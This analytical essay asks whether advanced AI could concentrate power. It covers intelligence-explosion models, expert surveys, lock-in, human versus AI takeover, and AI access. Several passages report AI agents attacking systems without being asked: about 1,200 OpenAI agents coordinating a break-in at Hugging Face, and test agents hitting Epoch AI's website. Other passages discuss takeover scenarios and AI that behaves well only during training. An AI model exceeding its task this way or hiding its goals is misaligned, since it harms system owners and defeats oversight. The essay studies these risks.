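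They also estimate how large an automated research staff could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that lasted up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about twenty million researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower than twenty million. The estimate also depends on the assumption that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

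Whether such a workforce would produce an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from economics. Let A be the quality of a company's software and E its research effort. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good gives the company twice as many researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A then becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is smaller, progress gradually fades.

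Historical estimates from three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress will be ten times as fast as today after about seventeen months.

Now suppose a rival follows exactly the same path four months behind. When the leader first automates all its research, its software is a little less than twice as good as the rival's. Seventeen months later, it is roughly twenty times as good, even though the rival is still four months behind.

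This calculation relies on shaky estimates. Progress accelerates only if λ divided by β is above 1. The central estimates of this ratio run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90% range includes values well below 1. The estimates come from years when companies were adding computing power very quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on more chips.

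Other things could slow the process. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Chan and colleagues accept that there may be no explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. A major training run can take three months or more, which would be a serious obstacle to software doubling every two weeks. Useful data may run short, and a few tasks that AI can't do could hold up everything else.

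Any explosion in AI capabilities must eventually end, because there are physical limits to how good software and chips can be. A leader who reached those limits could improve no further, and a follower could reach them a few months later. So even an enormous lead would be permanent only if the leader used it to stop others from catching up.

### Whether the acceleration has begun

Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more people or chips. In their model, this happens when three numbers multiply to more than 1: how strongly software efficiency responds to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to software efficiency. They estimate that the first is about 1 and the third about 6.5, so the second has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

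For AI progress to be self-sustaining, each extra point on Epoch's index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI was speeding engineers up at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% a point, and reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points, so on these figures AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

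The fourfold figure comes from people rating their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each point has been increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. So the average could be well below the threshold while the latest models are close to it. The calculation is very rough, since AI companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI workers.

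A company could still pull ahead without crossing this threshold. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data to improve the AI further. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening at individual companies. This process is slower than improving software because it requires building data centres, but it favours whichever company customers like most.

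They also expect AI progress to speed up first in narrow areas where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. So a company might become vastly better than its rivals at writing efficient code without being much better at running a factory or understanding a foreign government. That would make a large lead less useful for ruling a country, although software skill includes hacking, one of the abilities that worry Forethought most.

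### What a large lead could do to checks on power

Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none is far better than the rest at making and carrying out plans. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, perhaps in hacking first. People with secret access to much better AI could use it to persuade the officials meant to restrain them. Chan and colleagues also repeat Forethought's point about automating the state, but Tom Davidson co-wrote both papers, so this isn't independent support.

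These are claims about what would follow an explosion, and the paper gives little evidence of how large a lead would have to be to overwhelm a court or a rival army. A legislature doesn't need to be as clever as a president to vote him out, as long as the police and army still accept the vote.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest that rapid technological change might give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. This reverses the roles in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of how the vote spread, in which the poor briefly pose a threat and use that opportunity to win lasting political rights. A one-year lead could be enough to secure lasting power if the leader used it to rewrite the constitution or disable rivals' data centres.

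Other countries would probably see this coming, and Chan and colleagues warn that rivals might threaten or attack a state they expected to get far ahead. They also list reasons why checks on the leader's power might survive. Other people may get the same technology soon enough, and some advances could help defenders more than attackers. Even a superhuman AI would have to wait for physical experiments and supply chains.

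The leader might not control its own AI either. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Chan and colleagues fear that as AI takes over research, humans will lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice such problems. A company that gained a huge lead by automating its research might therefore have built an AI it could not safely use to dominate anyone, and the danger would then be an AI takeover rather than a concentration of power.

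### Could one economy outgrow the world?

A leader might also end up with nearly everything without attacking anyone, simply by growing faster for long enough. Suppose one country has 25% of world output, about as much as any country has today, and AI lets it grow by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. At first it produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. Each year that ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. To have 99% of world output, the country must produce 99 times as much as everyone else, so the ratio has to rise 297-fold. This takes

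ln(297) / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 24.5 years.

It would have more than half of world output within five years and 90% after about fourteen. Nobody else would have become poorer. Everyone else's output would have roughly doubled over the whole period, but their share of the total would be 1%. This is an extreme case of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nobody else ever learns to grow as fast. If other countries copied the leader after five years and then also grew by 30%, its share would stop rising at about 52%, or below 27% if they copied it after only four months. Four months is too optimistic, because a country that copies a model still has to build the power stations, factories and robots. But the result depends far more on the delay than on how fast the leader grows.

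The comparison also assumes steady growth for simplicity. If growth kept accelerating, as it does in an intelligence explosion, a follower who stayed a fixed number of years behind would become ever smaller relative to the leader. The outgrowing argument is therefore much stronger if acceleration in software carries over to the physical economy, which nobody has yet observed.

The leader's need to trade would also limit its advantage. After 24.5 years of 30% growth, its economy would be about 600 times its original size, and it would struggle to supply that economy with only its own land, metal and energy. If it bought what it needed, the sellers would grow richer too, and they could threaten to stop selling. The leader might find ways to manage without them. It might also take what it needed by force, but then it would no longer be outgrowing the world peacefully.

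Rivals could also use force. A country that expected to have almost no influence in twenty years would have a reason to act while it still could. Output isn't the same as military power, because a nuclear power with a small economy can do terrible damage to a large one, at least until someone builds a reliable defence against nuclear weapons. The calculation also treats a country as a single owner, so it doesn't show how much power its government, its AI companies and its voters would each have.

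### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years.

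Power centralisation came fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks at 3.49. The experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8), and an 11% chance if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, and only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

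The 18% also covers unfair distribution of AI's benefits and rising inequality, so it isn't the chance that a few people will rule the world by 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. An expert who expected AI to make the rich much richer could have given a high number without expecting anyone to lose the right to vote.

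Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues. Domain experts also tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Power centralisation was among the risks where the panel disagreed more about the chance of catastrophe, partly because there is no historical record to start from. The study is useful evidence that people who work on AI risk take this danger about as seriously as AI-enabled weapons, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is.

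### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and will change society over decades. They distinguish between inventing better methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt those products, each of which has its own delays. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals, armies and power companies have good reasons to be even slower.

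Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A system may do brilliantly on a test and still change very little in the world, because people decide what it can access and is allowed to do. On this view, a company with far better AI would have a better product, but it would still need customers, permits and electricity. They also worry that restricting AI to a few trusted organisations in the name of safety would itself concentrate power.

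Evidence from ordinary businesses supports them so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The public also still has leverage over AI companies, because the companies want to build data centres near people's homes. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

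Their argument is weaker for AI research. An AI company doesn't have to persuade a cautious hospital to adopt its model before using it to help build the next one. The company understands the model and can start using an improvement the same day. If an explosion happens at all, it could therefore begin inside AI companies while most of the economy looks normal. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster coding doesn't guarantee faster discoveries, and the 9% estimate gives them some support for now.

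They also predicted that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI beat professional canvassers at raising real money for charity, is some evidence against this. But giving to charity isn't really acting against one's interests, so the prediction hasn't clearly failed.

AI could concentrate power even if it turns out to be a normal technology, because normal technologies have done so before. Standard Oil controlled most American oil refining in the late nineteenth century, and the Bell company dominated American telephones for much of the twentieth, both without a product that improved itself. The government eventually broke up both companies, but an AI company that gradually gained a hold over the economy might be able to prevent this.

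## Would concentrated power be worse than dispersed power?

The argument's fourth premise is that a few people with unchecked control of AI would use that power badly or keep it for a very long time. Unchecked rulers have a terrible record, and AI could remove some of what used to end their rule. But dispersed power also has dangers, such as arms races and wars between great powers, and some people think a single strong authority could be the lesser evil.

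### What unchecked rulers have done

The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. 80,000 Hours uses this example to argue that a small group with unchecked power can commit atrocities that would appal most people. Democracy makes this harder, because a large part of the population has to support the government's general direction. Vietnam invaded Cambodia and drove the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979. A government that ruled the whole world could not be removed this way, because there would be no other country to invade it.

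Plenty of dictators have not committed mass murder, so the worst case doesn't tell us what to expect from the next one. But the people who seize power are not a random sample. Suppose 2% of those who could seize power are ruthless, and they are twenty times as likely as the others to try. About 29% of those who try will then be ruthless. These numbers are invented, but a small minority can easily become a large share of the people in charge.

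80,000 Hours mentions a more hopeful possibility, that someone might take power reluctantly because other people were racing to build unsafe AI. This could happen, but any ambitious person could use the race as an excuse, so we couldn't learn much from a new ruler's claim that he had no choice.

People have also long worried that power corrupts. A ruler who starts out with good intentions will sometimes find other people's interests inconvenient, and if nobody can remove him, he can ignore them without consequence.

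### How much depends on one ruler

It is hard to measure how much a ruler's character matters, because leaders can cause bad times but bad times can also drive leaders from office. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, and they checked that earlier growth did not predict it.

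They found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000. For each, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before the death with its average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth varies a lot even when the leader stays the same, so they asked whether it changed more around these deaths than a country's normal ups and downs would predict. Their statistic, J, compares the variance of the changes with the variance they would expect if leaders made no difference. In that case J should be about 1, but it was 1.312. If each leader's ability is unrelated to his predecessor's, the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is

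σ × √((J − 1)/T) = 6 × √(0.312/5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year,

where σ is the standard deviation of annual growth, about 6 points, and T is the five-year period.

For autocrats, J was 1.621 and the effect was 2.1 points. Jones and Olken detected no effect for leaders of democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature constrained them.

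An effect of 2.1 points adds up to a large difference if a ruler stays in power for long. If a country would grow by 2% a year under an average autocrat, its economy would grow to 2.2 times its size in twenty years under one who is a standard deviation better. It would shrink slightly over the same period if the autocrat were a standard deviation worse than average. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao in their data and by 5.9% a year after his death.

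On average, though, growth neither rose nor fell when leaders died. The study therefore shows that weak checks make a country's choice of ruler riskier, not that autocrats are bad for growth. Jones and Olken also found that how long a leader had held office did not predict how growth changed after his death. If power steadily made rulers worse at managing the economy, the deaths of long-serving rulers should have helped more. This is mild evidence against the view that power corrupts, but a ruler can become crueller without slowing economic growth.

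Later research is divided. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different method and also found significant effects of political leaders, particularly outside democracies. *Leader Value Added* tried to measure each leader's contribution, and found that leaders outside democracies were no more likely than democratic ones to have a statistically significant effect. Both results could be right, because if growth is more erratic in autocracies, a larger effect there could be just as hard to detect in any one case. Still, the contrast between autocracies and democracies is less certain than Jones and Olken's study alone would suggest.

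Jones and Olken's figures may understate how much rulers matter in other ways because, as they point out, a leader can change a policy more easily than the growth of a whole economy. They also found no effect in the poorest countries. If that is because rulers there lack a state strong enough to carry out their wishes, as Jones and Olken speculate, AI could remove that limit.

### Rule that outlasts the ruler

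A dictator's wishes may not outlast him, because his successors have their own. But Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AI could make it possible to carry out one person's or group's wishes for millions of years. This would be a case of lock-in, in which some feature of the world becomes very likely to last for a very long time. People who believed in lock-in had not always defended it well, and *Weak point in “most important century”* describes its author's own earlier discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

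Forethought starts with the problem of recording what the ruler wants. A written constitution doesn't cover situations its writers never considered, but an AI that had learned a ruler's views in great detail could judge what he would have wanted in them. Copying protects this record from damage. If each copy has a 1% chance of containing a particular error, and the errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Storing the copies in different places prevents one fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

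The regime then needs AI systems that will act on these wishes, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that very capable AI will do what its makers intend. Forethought thinks people could solve this problem given enough time. If they never solved it but kept building more powerful systems, the likely result would be rule by AI rather than a return to ordinary politics.

An AI that kept learning might also gradually change its values. To prevent this, the regime could start an unaltered copy of the original AI for each important decision and tell it only what it needed to know. The regime could also ask many copies with slightly different experiences to vote. A very cautious regime could ban any line of thought that might lead to a change of values, which might mean ending philosophy.

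Dictatorships have also ended because of foreign armies, revolts, new technologies and the deaths of their leaders. A world government with loyal AI soldiers would have little to fear from armies or revolts, and could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival force. Ageing may matter less than expected. Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Guards who never turned on him would therefore do more to help a dictator rule for centuries than a cure for old age would.

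These claims are about what is possible, not what is likely. They also assume that the regime already dominates the world, or that most major powers agree to set it up. The weakest step is probably the one about changing values, since Forethought admits it can't rule out every way they might change. It is most confident about a regime that would accept complete stagnation on Earth, and less confident about one that had to survive for trillions of years. But a cruel regime could be a catastrophe even if it lasted for far less time.

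Keeping power dispersed wouldn't necessarily prevent lock-in either. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that the world enters some state it can never leave. The chance that it does so within a thousand years is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The annual chance may change, but even a small risk adds up over the years if nobody reduces it. Forethought also points out that people could use the same technology to preserve good things, such as basic rights or a system that only a democratic vote could change. The danger is in making something permanent before people can find out what is wrong with it.

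### Losing the chance to correct moral mistakes

80,000 Hours asks us to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Most people who held those views were not evil, so even a well-meaning ruler could do great harm by making his views permanent. When power is dispersed, somebody is more likely to question what everyone else accepts, and other countries can see the results when people try something different.

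Britain's campaign against the slave trade gives some support to both sides. Dispersed power at home helped abolitionists change British policy, since a king with unchecked power could simply have ignored them. But Britain could suppress other countries' slave trading only because its navy was so much stronger than theirs.

A ruler might also care about morality and spend more time thinking about it than a busy electorate would. 80,000 Hours accepts that this could lead to more moral reflection, though it would draw on a narrow range of experience. The ruler would have to want to hear that he was wrong. He could ask an AI adviser to argue with him, but he could switch it off if its arguments were too persuasive.

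### What concentrated power might prevent

Competition can make AI more dangerous. A company may release a system before it has finished testing it, because it could lose the market to a rival if it waits. Without rivals, it could take its time. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. And if only one organisation had AI that could help make a biological weapon, terrorists would find it much harder to get that help.

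These benefits would be large, even under a fairly selfish authority, since it wouldn't want to die in a pandemic or lose control of its own AI. But they depend on somebody having already won, and 80,000 Hours replies that the struggle for that power could make competition much worse.

Suppose an extra month of safety work would cut the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points, and the developer would lose 100 units of value in a disaster. The work is then worth 5 units. But the delay would also cut the developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to 40%. If finishing first is worth 10 units more than finishing second, as it might be in ordinary business, the expected loss from the delay is 1 unit and the developer should accept it. If the winner will rule over the loser, finishing first might be worth 100 units more. The expected loss is then 10 units, so the developer will do better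 by skipping the work.

The argument about war has the same problem, since a country might attack a rival that was about to gain a permanent lead. So the case for concentration is much better as a description of a world where power is already concentrated than as a plan for concentrating it.

Misuse is the hardest danger for defenders of dispersed power to answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which Forethought cites. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from cheap materials. He worries that some future invention could be that destructive and that easy to use. Civilisation would then probably not survive unless governments became far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other.

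Suppose all eight billion people had access to such a weapon and only one in a hundred million, or 80 people, wanted to use it. If each had a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed that year would be about 55% (1 − 0.99^80). Punishing the culprit afterwards would be no use, so somebody would have to stop all 80 in advance.

The argument is sound if such a weapon exists. Whether AI will create one is uncertain, and defences may improve as well. It also doesn't follow that one ruler has to control everything. 80,000 Hours lists regulation, international agreements and better technical safety work as other ways to deal with these risks. Some measures help with both problems. For example, checking whether anyone has tampered with an AI system's goals makes it harder for a human or an AI to take over. But the more destructive the weapon is, the more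 reliably these methods have to work.

### Could a secure ruler be a kind one?

Dictators imprison and torture people partly because they fear losing power. If AI made a ruler completely secure, he would gain nothing by jailing his critics. This is a reasonable point about some of today's repression, but it doesn't cover cruelty from spite or fanaticism, as 80,000 Hours notes. Security would also remove the main penalty for cruelty, since nobody could strike or revolt in response.

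A ruler would probably also have to keep repressing people to stay secure. The dominant regime that Forethought describes might need only enough surveillance to stop people from building terrible weapons, forming an institution as strong as the regime, or leaving to settle other parts of space. People might be free to criticise such a ruler, but they could never organise well enough to replace him.

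Abundance gives a better reason for hope. 80,000 Hours suggests that most people could live far better than the richest people do now, if those in power allowed it. Economists often assume that the value of money to its owner rises with its logarithm, so each extra pound matters less to someone who already has a lot. On that assumption, a ruler with 1,000 units of wealth who gave away 30 would lose about a twelfth as much value as a ruler with 100 who did the same. However, giving away 30% would be an equal loss for both. So abundance makes keeping everyone fed and housed a small sacrifice for a ruler, but doesn't make it any easier to give people a constant share of a growing economy.

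Under concentrated power, people might be rich but have no say in how that power is used. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats a permanent loss of meaningful influence as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive and prosper. Someone who cares mainly about health and comfort could reasonably disagree, as long as the ruler and his successors stayed generous.

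### Rule by a few humans compared with rule by AI

The case for putting a few trusted people in charge of AI to prevent an AI takeover assumes that humans would be better rulers than AI systems. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking humans would be worse, although he calls his argument a rough research note.

He thinks today's AI systems are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, and he expects training to preserve some of this advantage. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it. AI developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can monitor an AI far more closely than a society can monitor a person.

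But we should compare the AIs and humans that would actually seize power, and those AIs could be worse than those humans even if AIs have better values on average. Suppose we score everyone's values, the scores for humans and AIs are each normally distributed, and anyone who scores below −1 would take over if they could. Human scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores have a better mean, 1, but a standard deviation of 3 because we know much less about them. The humans who would take over then score about −1.5 on average, while the AIs that would take over score about −2.8.

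Davidson raises this problem himself, but he doesn't think bad values are the main reason an AI would seize power. It might do so because its developers failed to teach it to accept human control, even though they taught it to care about people. But humans who seize power are probably more selfish and ruthless than average. They may also be sadistic or want revenge, which he thinks is less likely in an AI.

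Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to lead to human extinction. Even a tyrant usually wants other people around to love, admire or fear him, and as long as people survive, their situation might improve. A defender of Davidson's view answered that a tyrant might prefer AI companions who were funnier and more attractive than humans, and that Hitler might have killed almost everyone if he hadn't needed helpers. Such a tyrant is possible but would be unusual, whereas an AI whose goal had nothing to do with people might kill everyone because they were in the way.

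The critics also doubted that good behaviour in training reveals much about an AI's goals. A sufficiently capable system might behave well during training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns rewards. Developers increasingly train AI by rewarding it for completing tasks, and systems trained by trial and error have often learned goals their trainers didn't intend. Davidson accepts that this kind of training could produce AI that is hard-working and successful without being kind.

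Much of this disagreement depends on how hard it is to give AI good values. If it is easy, an AI that took over might well be decent and Davidson could be right, but if it is hard, the AI's goals could be almost anything. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a reason not to assume that AI agents trying to complete a task will behave as well as a polite chatbot, though it doesn't settle the question.

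Extinction seems more likely if AI takes over, and deliberate cruelty more likely if humans do. Which humans are in charge also matters a great deal. A criminal who had stolen a powerful model would probably be a much worse ruler than a government that still had to answer to a parliament. So the comparison gives us a strong reason to protect AI models from theft, but no reason to choose either kind of takeover.

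### Controlling one dangerous capability

Much of the case for concentration applies only to a few dangerous technologies. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep live smallpox virus. This control is very tight, but it gives neither laboratory power over elections, newspapers or courts, and two rival countries hold the virus rather than one ruler.

AI is harder to separate in this way. A system that can help someone make a biological weapon can also help them develop medicines, write laws and plan campaigns. If one organisation kept the whole system to itself to protect the public from biological weapons, it would also have sole use of the system's other abilities. Sharing access among several independent bodies would reduce the danger from that monopoly, and would also help to prevent coups. A company could also refuse dangerous requests while letting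 people use the rest of the system, but this is much harder to enforce once anyone can download and alter the model.

Enforcement is the hardest part, because preventing 80 unknown people from building a weapon could require watching everyone. One participant in the LessWrong discussion feared that any adequate response to such weapons would look like a totalitarian surveillance state. He suggested that people could instead let each other's AI scan their computers for signs of biological or nuclear weapons work and report only what crossed an agreed threshold. This might protect both privacy and safety, but only if people could verify that the scanners reported nothing else. A government or company that secretly controlled the scanners could use them to spy on everyone.

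## Would giving everyone access to AI keep power dispersed?

The obvious alternative to entrusting AI to a few people is to give everyone access to it. Whether that would prevent a few people from controlling AI depends on the kind of access. "Access" can mean using a model on someone else's computers, holding a copy of its weights (its trained parameters), having the compute to run it at scale, or having a say in how its developer builds it. People can have one of these without the others, and some give far more leverage than others.

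### Four kinds of access

Most people use hosted models, which run on a company's computers. Like Pettit's doorkeeper, the company can cut off a customer whenever it likes. It can also make the model refuse certain requests or replace it with a worse one, and a government can order the company to do any of these things. On 12 June 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for all users, according to *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026). A hosted model can make someone much more productive, but it gives them little leverage over the host beyond their fee and the threat to switch to a rival.

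Someone who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need the developer's permission to keep using them. A government could still ban the model or seize the computers running it, but it would have to find those computers first. This gives people some independence, which shrinks over time if the developer stops publishing new versions. If capability doubles every four months, a year-old copy is an eighth as capable as the newest model.

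The weights are also useless without compute. A trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, take up 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. Most people would have to rent a large enough computer, and the company renting it out could cut them off. People who own their chips are safer, but they still need electricity and, eventually, new chips. Running the model gives them labour, which they can sell, withhold or use against an opponent.

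A say in how a developer builds AI can affect everybody, including people who never use it. Forethought suggests several ways to share this say, including strong independent boards, and contracts that let both governments and companies veto dangerous projects. Countries could also share it, as the United States, Britain and Canada shared a say over nuclear weapons through a joint committee during the Second World War. Owners can dismiss a board and legislatures can repeal a law, so this kind of access is safest when several parties must agree to remove it.

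Outsiders can see what an AI developer is doing without having a say in it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators might notice a serious problem, but somebody with authority would still have to act on it.

### Equal models don't make equal power

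Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents had been working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A customer running three agents on the same model would have one ten-thousandth of that labour. If the work could be divided perfectly, a job that would take Anthropic's agents one day would take hers about 27 years.

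Most work can't be, and 30,000 agents would often duplicate one another's efforts. But even if output rose only with the square root of the number of agents, Anthropic would still get 100 times as much done as the customer.

Agents aren't equivalent to employees either. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. So 30,000 agents can probably do the work of far fewer than 30,000 people. But the customer's three agents have the same faults, so this doesn't close the gap between her and Anthropic.

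The gap matters much more for some purposes than others. Someone who wants to understand her tenancy agreement may need only one good agent, and it makes no difference how many her landlord has. In a contest, each side's chances depend on how much labour the other side has. Economists often model a contest by giving a side with x units of effort a chance of winning equal to

x^r / (x^r + y^r),

where y is the other side's effort and r measures how much extra effort helps. If r is 1, three agents beat 30,000 about 0.01% of the time. If r is 0.1, as it might be in a court case where the facts are clear, they win about 28% of the time. The customer's chances get close to even only if extra agents hardly help at all.

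The public as a whole would not be outnumbered in this way. A million customers with three agents each would have a hundred times as many agents as Anthropic's platform. But the customers would have to agree on how to use their agents, the same difficulty workers face in organising a strike. If all the agents ran on hosted models, the host could also stop them all at once.

Many people don't use the AI models already available. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that use of Claude around the world remained "persistently uneven". Anthropic has also described a future in which a company of 100 people uses AI to do the work of an organisation of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This would help small companies compete with large ones, provided they could afford the compute.

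### The case for wide access

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made the best-known case for spreading technology selectively. He calls his approach "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. A year after first proposing the idea, he reviewed it in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025).

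Buterin wants people to develop technology faster, but to favour technology that improves defence over technology that makes harm easier. He also favours technology that spreads power rather than letting an elite decide what is right for everyone. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, and Community Notes, a system that lets users of a social network add context to misleading posts. He compares the result to democratic Switzerland rather than to a medieval society of lords and castles.

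Part of his motive is distrust of anyone who offers to manage AI on everybody else's behalf. In a passage that Unchained quotes, he complains about plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping they use it wisely. But he doesn't think everyone should have unlimited access to AI. He has also proposed legal liability for the people who build, supply and use AI, and a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" through industrial hardware, according to Coinlive.

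Defensive technology is often hard to tell from offensive technology. A program that finds holes in software helps defenders repair them and criminals exploit them. People dealt fairly well with smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, as an optimist can point out, but only after the damage had started. That would be too late for a danger that killed everyone the first time.

Advocates of open weights go further and want developers to publish the models themselves. The June order supports one of their arguments, because a hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept it when Anthropic's customers lost theirs. Outside researchers can also study a published model without asking the developer's permission. Because open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, they limit how much developers of closed models can charge or demand.

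These are good arguments for keeping strong open-weight models available, but they don't show that people could rely on those models in a struggle for power. A developer can stop publishing its models once its lead becomes valuable enough. If most people relied on the same published model, they would all be exposed to any hidden flaw or secret loyalty it had.

Forethought would give different people access to different AI abilities. It would keep military AI away from the public and give hacking abilities to defenders first. It thinks employees and auditors should be able to use AI that is good at AI research, so that nobody can give an AI a secret loyalty too sophisticated for others to find. It also thinks most people should have AI that is good at strategy. If that is too dangerous, it says developers should still give this AI to auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.

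Sharing a dangerous ability with a few organisations can remove much of the risk of a coup without making the ability available to everyone, including terrorists. Suppose each organisation with access has a 10% chance of siding with someone who is plotting a coup. If only one organisation has access, there is a 10% chance that nobody with access will resist. If five have access and decide independently, the chance that none of them will resist is 0.001%.

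If each organisation also has a 2% chance a year of misusing the system or letting a thief use it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% a year with five organisations and 87% with a hundred. On these invented numbers, the first few organisations provide nearly all the protection against a coup, while the danger of misuse keeps rising as more are added. The choice of organisations matters too, since five whose leaders owe their jobs to the same president are unlikely to decide independently.

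### Misuse, and weights that nobody can recall

The best recent evidence of danger concerns hacking. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model trained to find security flaws for people with permission to look for them. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that in an early trial on the Firefox browser, the model found 81 previously unknown flaws that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated high severity. A criminal with the same model could presumably have found many of them too.

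AI agents have also attacked other people's systems without anyone asking them to. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face in July, Epoch AI reported three incidents in October involving agents that another organisation was testing. Some of these agents tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website. OpenAI measured this problem by giving its models a hard task surrounded by easy targets that they weren't supposed to touch. Without safety instructions, the previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, attacked at least one of these targets in 5.51% of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it was given the instructions.

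This evidence is limited because OpenAI designed the test itself, and a model may behave differently outside it. Neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges, so good security still works against them. The break-ins were accidents, so we can't use them to estimate how many people would deliberately use such a model to cause harm. But they do show that an agent can be dangerous even when its user means no harm.

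The danger from biological weapons is harder to judge. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and apparently made nobody seriously ill. Its failure suggests that practical skill was as much an obstacle as knowledge. An AI that could coach someone through failed experiments would reduce this obstacle, but a high score on written questions about viruses doesn't show that a model can do so. Researchers can watch beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks with AI, but settling the question would require having them try to make a weapon, which would be unethical.

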